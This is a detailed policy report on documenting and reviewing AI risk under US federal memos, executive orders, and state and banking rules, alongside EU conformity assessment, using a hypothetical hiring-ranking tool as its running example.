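Phrases such as "when appropriate" give agencies a lot of discretion. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the Transportation Security Administration entered "not applicable" under appeals for a high-impact screening tool called Answer Engine. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the tool could take away someone's freedom to travel. An agency that considers an appeal inappropriate should at least record its reasons.

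### The seven items of the assessment

M-25-21 prescribes the assessment's minimum contents but no form. The last column of this table continues the example.

| Item | Evidence the memo requires | What the agency could write |
|---|---|---|
| A. Purpose and expected benefit | Specific metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the existing process | Officials spend 4,000 hours a year reading applications and would spend 600 with the tool |
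| B. Data and model | A summary of the data used to design, train, test and run the AI, and of its fitness for the purpose | The vendor trained the tool on 300,000 applications to four private employers, none of them for federal jobs |
| C. Potential impacts | Documentation of effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigation | The tool shortlists older applicants less often. Officials will read ten further CVs per vacancy |
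| D. Reassessment | A schedule, and procedures to follow after significant modifications | Every 12 months, and before the agency accepts a new version |
| E. Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | $120,000 a year for the licence, tests and training, against $170,000 of staff time |
| F. Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who was not involved in development | The civil rights office asks for a test on disability |
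| G. Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | The head of personnel signs and dates the assessment |

The saving in item A assumes that each application takes six minutes to read. Officials now read all 40,000 applications, but with the tool they would read only 15 for each of the 400 vacancies. This would make hiring faster, but the estimate doesn't show whether the agency would hire better people. Under M-25-21, agencies should use measures that "anticipate real-world outcomes", so the agency might also track how many new employees are still in their jobs after a year.

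For item B, the agency must describe how the data were collected and prepared and, when applicable, what information the data contain about groups protected by federal anti-discrimination law. For example, the old applications probably reveal age through graduation dates, even if the vendor removed dates of birth.

Item C covers the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it, so an agency can compare the tool with its own staff. If officials reading CVs by hand shortlist younger applicants 3 percentage points more often than equally qualified older ones, a tool with a gap of 1.4 points would be an improvement, though the gap could still be unlawful. To make this argument, the agency would need to test its officials on the same CVs as the tool.

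The reassessment in item D depends partly on what counts as a *significant modification*, which M-25-21 defines as a change to the AI or its context that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency could make such a modification without changing the software, for example by using the hiring tool to choose people for promotion.

None of the seven items requires a risk rating, and the memo sets no level of acceptable risk, but an agency must stop using the AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The assessment covers costs and savings as well as civil rights, but the memo has no formula for trading one against the other. An agency should be wary of inventing one, because saving $50,000 a year would be no defence to a claim of age discrimination.

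### Testing without the vendor's code or data

Federal agencies buy much of their AI and often cannot inspect it. Memo M-25-21 still requires them to test it before deployment. An agency without access to the code, models or data must use other methods, such as querying the service and observing its outputs, or giving test data to the vendor and obtaining the results.

For the first method, the agency could use old applications for its own jobs to make 3,000 pairs that differ only in signs of age, then submit them through a test account. It would control the test and see every result. The second method is easier for the agency but gives the vendor a chance to study the test. Vought separately encourages agencies to check that vendors do not train their systems on the test data. The agency could therefore send the vendor 2,000 pairs, withhold the other 1,000, and run those itself. If the tool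 did much better on the pairs the vendor had seen, the agency would have reason to distrust the vendor's figures.

Neither method shows what data the vendor used to train the tool, so the agency needs the vendor's help with item B. The memo does not cover what to write if the vendor refuses. In that case, the agency should record what it asked for, what it did not receive and which extra tests it ran as a result. From December 2027, a vendor that also sells a new version of the tool in the EU should have dataset records in its Annex IV file, and the agency could ask for those.

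### What agencies must demand in contracts

OMB issued M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI, on the same day as M-25-21. M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). The agency buying the ranking tool should therefore make sure the contract provides the test access, training data summary and notice of new versions that it needs.

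M-25-21 also recommends that agencies consider contract terms that stop a vendor from using federal data to improve its commercial products without permission. It encourages agencies, where practicable, to document the AI's known limitations and the origin of its training data.

A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, is more specific but narrower. It carries out Executive Order 14319, which requires large language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

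- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

For some uses, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency may decide it needs more information from the vendor, including the results of bias tests and the instructions built into the system. It may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulations, so a company that adapts its model to the AI Act might have to disclose those changes to a US agency. Where practicable, agencies should not require vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

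These documents can help with items B and C of an impact assessment, but they do not replace it. M-26-04 mainly addresses political bias, and its example of a bias test uses pairs of questions on political topics. A model could pass that test and still rank older applicants too low. If the ranking tool does not use a language model, the agency only has to consider whether to apply the memo.

M-26-04 also has an enforcement mechanism that M-25-21 lacks. Agencies should make the relevant contract terms material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

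Agencies have since added their own rules. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) set mandatory documentation standards and contract safeguards for AI across the department. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent guidance on the two principles to its acquisition leaders in October.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a standard clause in March. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June revision covers language models that process government data. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA's new contract language applies from 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested.

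### Who reviews the assessment and who signs it

The independent reviewer must work in the agency and must not have taken part in "the development". This wording suits software that an agency builds itself. When an agency buys a finished product, none of its staff developed it, so even the official who chose the ranking tool could arguably review the assessment. A review by someone outside the personnel department, with no stake in the purchase, would be much more convincing.

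The reviewer looks for concerns and gaps. The agency must include any comments in the assessment and show them to the person who signs to accept the risk before that person decides. The memo does not require the signatory to answer or follow the comments. A short written reply to each comment would let readers tell later whether the signatory overlooked a warning or had a reason to reject it.

M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level and encourages them to choose someone accountable for the work's results. For the ranking tool, this could be the head of personnel. That person knows how hiring works and will have to deal with the complaints, but also wants the vacancies filled quickly. The official's signature mainly establishes who inside the agency answers for the decision. Unlike a provider's signature on an EU declaration of conformity,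 it does not certify that the tool complies with the law.

### Waivers and the duty to stop

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the seven practices for a specific use. The officer must first determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. This determination requires a risk assessment specific to the system and its context.

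A waiver of the independent review might be justified for, say, an AI system that detects gas leaks in an agency's laboratory, because switching it off for two months until a reviewer is free could endanger the staff. The agency would still have to test the system, train its operators and complete the rest of the assessment.

The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate the waiver decision, must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if conditions change significantly. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB.

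OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set a deadline of 3 April 2026 for public summaries of waivers already in force. An agency that keeps an AI use out of its public records must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each.

If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality, but it can keep the rest of the software. The agency in the example could switch off the ranking and keep using the program to store applications.

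### What M-25-21 kept from the Biden memorandum

Much of this system predates the Trump administration. Executive Order 14179 required OMB to revise the Biden administration's AI memoranda, and M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which was issued on 28 March 2024. Friedler and Selbst trace both M-24-10 and the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to a decade of work by researchers, companies and campaigners on the harms of AI. They find the continuity between the two memos more striking than the differences. Friedler worked on both the Blueprint and M-24-10 and so has an interest in their legacy, but a comparison of the memos largely supports this view.

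| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories | One "high-impact" category |
| Impact assessment | Purpose and benefit, risks, and data | The same subjects, plus reassessment, costs, independent review and a signature |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Review during use | At least once a year | On a schedule the agency sets |
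| Discrimination | Separate duties to assess effects on equity and to monitor for discrimination | Part of potential impacts and general monitoring |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| Failure to comply | The agency must stop using the AI | The agency must stop using the AI |

OMB also told agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) not to use AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. M-25-21 keeps the analysis of benefits but drops that test. It also removes elections and many uses in education from the list of purposes presumed to need safeguards.

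Friedler and Selbst see the more explicit focus on managing risk and the lower priority given to bias and equity as the two biggest changes. The loss of the notice requirement may matter as much to individuals, because an appeal is of little use to a rejected applicant who is never told that a tool ranked their application.

Friedler and Selbst call such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn the broad principles of executive orders into instructions that officials can follow. The same instructions have to work for software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that estimates veterans' risk of suicide, so M-25-21 lists subjects to cover and lets each agency choose its measurements. Because agencies can choose different measurements, their assessments are hard to compare.

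### After the deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had to document the seven practices for each high-impact use by 3 April 2026 or stop that use. M-25-21 does not require them to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders depend mostly on the inventories of AI uses that agencies post each year. OMB's reporting guidance has nine questions about the safeguards for a deployed high-impact use. Eight are multiple-choice or tick-box questions, including one on whether the agency has completed an impact assessment. The other takes a free-text answer about potential impacts and how the agency identified them.

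The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 12% of the uses, or roughly 430, are high-impact. The share was 16% in 2024. It fell partly because NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, most of them in research. Without NASA's extra entries, the share would still have fallen to about 13.5%.

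Agencies also listed 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under M-25-21 but that officials decided were not. Many agencies argued that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. Friedler told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. The figures are therefore better evidence of what agencies disclose than of how much risky AI they use.

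FedScoop, a news site on government technology, contacted 28 agencies around the deadline for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The results varied widely:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs answered all nine questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to development.
- The Department of Labor reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short.
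- NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact, which removed the duty to comply.
- The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

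Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary. Agencies can avoid most of the duties more easily by relabelling a use as not high-impact or returning it to a pilot, neither of which requires the yearly certification that a waiver does.

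In January, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active high-impact AI uses and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it had judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025. The app had no appeal process, and its impact assessment was still unfinished.

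ICE also had its own version of the ranking tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score CVs. It began using the tool in January 2026 while still working on the pre-deployment tests and the impact assessment. The deadline for documenting both was three months away, but tests completed after launch could not protect the first applicants. ICE had retired the tool by July.

DHS posted its update that month, more than three months late. It filled in most of the missing answers, but it also downgraded a border identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and removed its safeguard entries. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's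 own minimal standards.

The assessments remain largely unavailable to the public. FedScoop's survey found updated inventories but did not mention any published assessments. The Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment forms in a "secure repository", according to its compliance plan, which FedScoop reported on separately. The public summaries can also become less informative. Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs published less about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024.

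Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can see more. The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact AI uses. In September, its inspector general called for the agency to classify such uses better and set up an AI governance board, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

The most detailed findings concern the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In March, the Government Accountability Office (2026), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. The IRS's written policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, but Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September the agency still had not assessed the risks of some uses.

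*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five IRS AI use cases and found no testing documents for four of them, although IRS staff described checking the quality of their data. The checks may well have been good, but without records, neither the inspector general nor the official accepting the risk could tell. IRS managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but the inspector general found that they had not made it a priority. The IRS promised to complete the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

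## What US rules ask of companies

Apart from duties in federal contracts, binding US requirements for AI risk assessments come mainly from state law. No current executive order on AI requires a private company to write a risk assessment or file one with the government, though for almost fifteen months an earlier order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

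President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing *dual-use foundation models*. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The order could reach private companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The companies had to report:

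- their training activities and plans, and how they protected them
- who held the model's weights and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company did about them

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological. Recruitment software fell far below these thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training a ranking model with 100 million parameters once on 300,000 applications of 1,000 word fragments each takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, roughly 500 million times fewer than the 10^26 threshold.

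Commerce began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers, according to Inside Government Contracts (2024). In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reports quarterly in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

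A later president could try to restore the duty if Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. For now, a compliance checklist that still includes sending red-team results to Commerce is out of date.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump returned to the largest models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

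1. The departments develop classified benchmarks, or secret tests, of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, in consultation with other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
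4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Taking part is voluntary. The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the period less precisely as a month of "pre-publication access", and reports that it was 90 days in an earlier draft.

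Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so agencies cannot use the section to create a licensing system, though Congress could still create one by law. The order provides for government access to participating developers' models, and the government does the testing. It does not call for a written risk assessment from the developers.

Whether developers can refuse in practice is less certain. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department export-control directive forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the same reporter that the result was "soft compliance", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a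 national security risk. These episodes show that the government has other ways to pressure developers, but the order still does not require them to file documents.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with more than ten companies at a closed meeting. They told the companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to 高. It was unclear afterwards whether the text was final.

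The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules, because the preview largely left out open-source developers.

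The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, as independent assessors. It also recommends public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

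The objection seems sound, although the NSA does not set the standard entirely alone, because the order shares the design of the benchmarks among three departments. Keeping some tests secret makes sense because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular result. But assessors with security clearance could check classified tests without publishing them, and criteria for trusted partners need not reveal any test.

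### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary agreement between Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
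- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Auditors need records, so a company that kept its promise under the accord would probably produce a large file. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

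California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

None of these measures is aimed at the systems that the EU calls high-risk. The firm that sells the ranking tool could ignore Executive Order 14409 and the accord, even if it built the tool on a frontier model. A program that unfairly rejects older applicants may have none of the hacking ability that these measures address.

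### Where written duties do arise

The rules for AI in hiring, credit and benefits come from state law and sector regulators. The table covers California's and Colorado's rules, which apply to several sectors, and the guidance for banks. New York City separately requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company writes | Retention and filing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
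| California privacy regulations | A covered business uses personal data in certain risky ways, including for automated decisions about jobs or loans | A risk assessment comparing harms with benefits | Keep it while the processing continues or for five years after completing it, whichever is longer. File summary information with the state | New uses since 1 January 2026; older uses by 31 December 2027; first filing by 1 April 2028 |
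| Colorado SB 26-189 | An automated tool materially influences a decision about a job, loan, home or similar opportunity | Developer's documentation; deployer's notices | Keep records for at least three years. No routine filing of these documents | 1 January 2027 |
| Federal guidance on model risk | A bank relies on a quantitative model | Inventory, model documentation and validation reports | Have them ready for bank examiners. The 2011 guidance sets no general retention period | 2011, with a newer letter from 2026 |

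### California's privacy risk assessment

California's rules come closest to the EU's idea of a documented risk assessment. They are part of the state's privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, so they apply only to businesses that meet at least one of its thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these as annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

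The regulations that the state's privacy agency adopted in September 2025 require a risk assessment for several activities, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information and using *automated decision-making technology* for a significant decision. Significant decisions are those about financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

The last trigger covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business's technology falls outside it if the human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If an employer uses the ranking tool on 200 applications and a recruiter reads only the top five, the recruiter is clearly involved in choosing among those five, but nobody has considered the other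 195. The employer would be taking a risk if it claimed that a human decided to reject them.

The firm that makes the tool may need its own assessment, because training such technology on personal information also requires one. A vendor below all the thresholds does not need one, even if its customers do.

The assessment must cover:

- the specific purpose of the processing, in more than generic terms such as "to improve our services"
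- the categories of personal information, and how the business collects, uses, shares and keeps them
- for automated decisions, the logic of the technology, its assumptions and limitations, and how the business uses the output
- the benefits, the possible harms to consumers (which can include discrimination) and the safeguards
- whether the business will go ahead, and who reviewed and approved the assessment

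California's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. The ranking firm could therefore count the hours recruiters save as a benefit, unlike under Article 9 of the AI Act. California accepts an assessment written for another law if it meets all of California's requirements, so the firm could reuse the descriptions and test results in its EU file and add the comparison of risks and benefits.

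A business must complete the assessment before it starts the activity, review it at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change. The annual filing gives the number of assessments and the kinds of information involved, but not the full report. A senior executive attests to the filing under penalty of perjury. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full report, which the business must produce within 30 days.

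These dates are separate from 1 January 2027, when California businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must also start giving people notice and access to information. They must offer an opt-out or, in some cases, a human appeal instead.

### Colorado's law after the rewrite

Colorado's new AI law does not require impact assessments. The state's original AI Act of 2024 would have required them every year, along with reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists both duties among those the new law drops. Guides written before May 2026 may still list Colorado as requiring impact assessments.

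Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It applies when a tool's output is more than a minor factor in a *consequential decision* and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. Companies of any size must comply, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that nonprofits must too.

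Colorado's law would cover the ranking tool if its shortlist affected hiring in the state. The law probably would not cover the tool that only copies facts from CVs into fixed fields, because it excludes narrow procedural tasks that produce no prediction or inference about a person. The EU has a similar exemption, but Colorado does not require a company that relies on its version to keep a written record.

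From 1 January 2027, the developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations, including known risks and situations in which nobody should use the tool
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices

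An employer using the tool must tell applicants about it beforehand. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong personal data, such as an employment date, but not a score. The applicant can also ask to have a person reconsider the decision, where commercially reasonable.

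The firm could take most of the documents Colorado requires of developers from the instructions for use that it wrote for EU customers. Its Colorado documents would not be enough to meet the EU rules, because Article 9 requires the firm to look for foreseeable risks and estimate them, while Colorado requires developers to report only known risks. A firm that never tested its tool for age bias could truthfully have little to report in Colorado.

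Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. The law also voids contract clauses that would make another party pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such tools, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The ranking firm therefore can't use its contract to pass that liability to the employer.

The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices and on human review by 1 January, and published an interim draft on 6 October. The accompanying letter included a promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise doesn't bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve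 months after the final rules. The Chamber represents businesses that would prefer fewer duties, but it is right that a company can't rely on a cover letter the way it could on a later date in the rules.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks documented their models long before AI laws existed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7, on the risk that a wrong or misused model will cause a bank to lose money or make bad decisions. The guidance covers any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, including a credit-scoring system, whether or not the bank calls it AI.

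Under the guidance, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and document each one well enough for an outsider to understand how it works, its assumptions and its limits. People independent of the developers should validate each model by checking its design, monitoring its performance and comparing its predictions with what happened. The bank should review each model at least once a year.

A newer letter, SR 26-2, addresses the same subject. Monitaur, a vendor of AI governance software, says in a short notice that the letter excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, it would cover a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that advises borrowers. Banks should take their current requirements from the letter itself and be careful with older checklists based on SR 11-7.

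Supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, though banks have strong reasons to satisfy their examiners. It also focuses mainly on the bank's own safety. A model could predict defaults accurately, pass validation and still treat older borrowers unfairly. Binding duties towards borrowers come from laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Act's regulations generally require lenders to keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months.

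### The federal effort to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants one national policy instead of different state rules. *Executive Order 14148*, a page on Trump's orders by the law firm Taft, identifies Executive Order 14365 as targeting state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome and fragmented. Trump signed the order in December 2025. 高 reports that it told the Department of Commerce to list such laws and sought to use federal funding to pressure states. It also called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

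An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by statute, which lawyers call *pre-emption*, and a court can block one that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The Senate rejected one attempt at pre-emption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove limits on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Colorado shows that pressure can lead a state to narrow its AI law without federal pre-emption. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Polis signed the narrower version less than three weeks later. Holland & Knight also mention federal opposition in the months before the rewrite. It is hard to know how much the lawsuit and the federal opposition each mattered, because Colorado businesses had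 their own objections to the original law.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could also delay the new version. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions. A company would be unwise to postpone its documentation in the hope that the federal government will cancel the requirement first.

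AI companies disagree about what, if anything, should replace the state laws. OpenAI wants federal rules to take precedence, while Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong, according to 高. This disagreement is mostly about frontier models. A federal law on them might leave state rules on hiring and credit untouched, so a company would need to check which state laws it displaced.

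### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. NIST does not certify companies against it. The framework has four functions. For the ranking tool, the firm would decide who is responsible for the tool's risks (govern), describe who could be harmed and how (map), test for those harms (measure), and choose what to fix first and keep checking the result (manage).

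The NIST framework overlaps with Article 9 but leaves more to the company. It does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate, so a company's claim to follow NIST does not establish whether a 1.4-point gap between age groups is acceptable. Following the framework also does not create a presumption of conformity in the EU.

The NIST framework matters legally when another rule refers to it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed officials to build it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and then take steps to make suitable parts mandatory, but that instruction ended with the order. Colorado's original AI Act would have given companies a defence if they followed the framework and met other conditions. The developer and deployer duties that replaced the Act do not mention NIST.

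The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it otherwise substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI (a companion to NIST's main framework) or another recognised framework. The company would need dated records to prove both the review and the compliance. Because the law refers to the most recent version of the profile, the records should identify the version the company used and show that someone checks for new ones.

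## How auditors and authorities examine the documents

Most Annex III systems can go on sale in the EU before anyone outside the company has read their documentation. An outside body examines the documentation before sale only for biometric systems and for AI in some regulated products. In a US federal agency, a colleague of the people who want to use the AI examines the documents first.

| System or use | Who examines the documents beforehand | Who can examine them later |
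|---|---|---|
| Annex III system other than biometrics | The provider | National market surveillance authority |
| Annex III biometric system | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | National market surveillance authority |
| AI in a product under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | The authority for that kind of product |
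| System built on the provider's own general-purpose model, or part of a very large online platform | As above, but the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment | Usually the AI Office |
| High-impact AI in a US agency | A reviewer inside the agency | Inspector general, Government Accountability Office (GAO) and OMB |

### The provider's own check

The firm that sells the ranking tool must use the procedure called internal control. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider does three things:

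1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and its monitoring after the sale, match what the documentation describes.

The third check is the easiest to skip because it requires looking beyond the file. If the firm's procedures call for an age test before every release, a reviewer could list the last six releases and look for a test report for each. If two reports are missing, the firm does not always follow the process it documented.

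Annex VI does not require this person to be independent of the developers, and it does not require a report. A firm would still benefit from choosing someone from another team and keeping that person's notes, because an authority may later ask how the firm reached its conclusion.

### When a notified body takes part

Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the Act's product requirements. EN 18286 is not enough because it covers the quality management system rather than those requirements. Unless more standards or specifications are published by December 2027, these providers will all need an assessment by a notified body. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

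The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the outside assessment:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. It hands over the technical documentation and the records of its quality management system, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17. It also reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
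3. If the evidence is too thin, the body can demand more of it or ask for further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body carries out its own, as appropriate.
4. The body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have failed, and it gives reasons for its request.
5. The body issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

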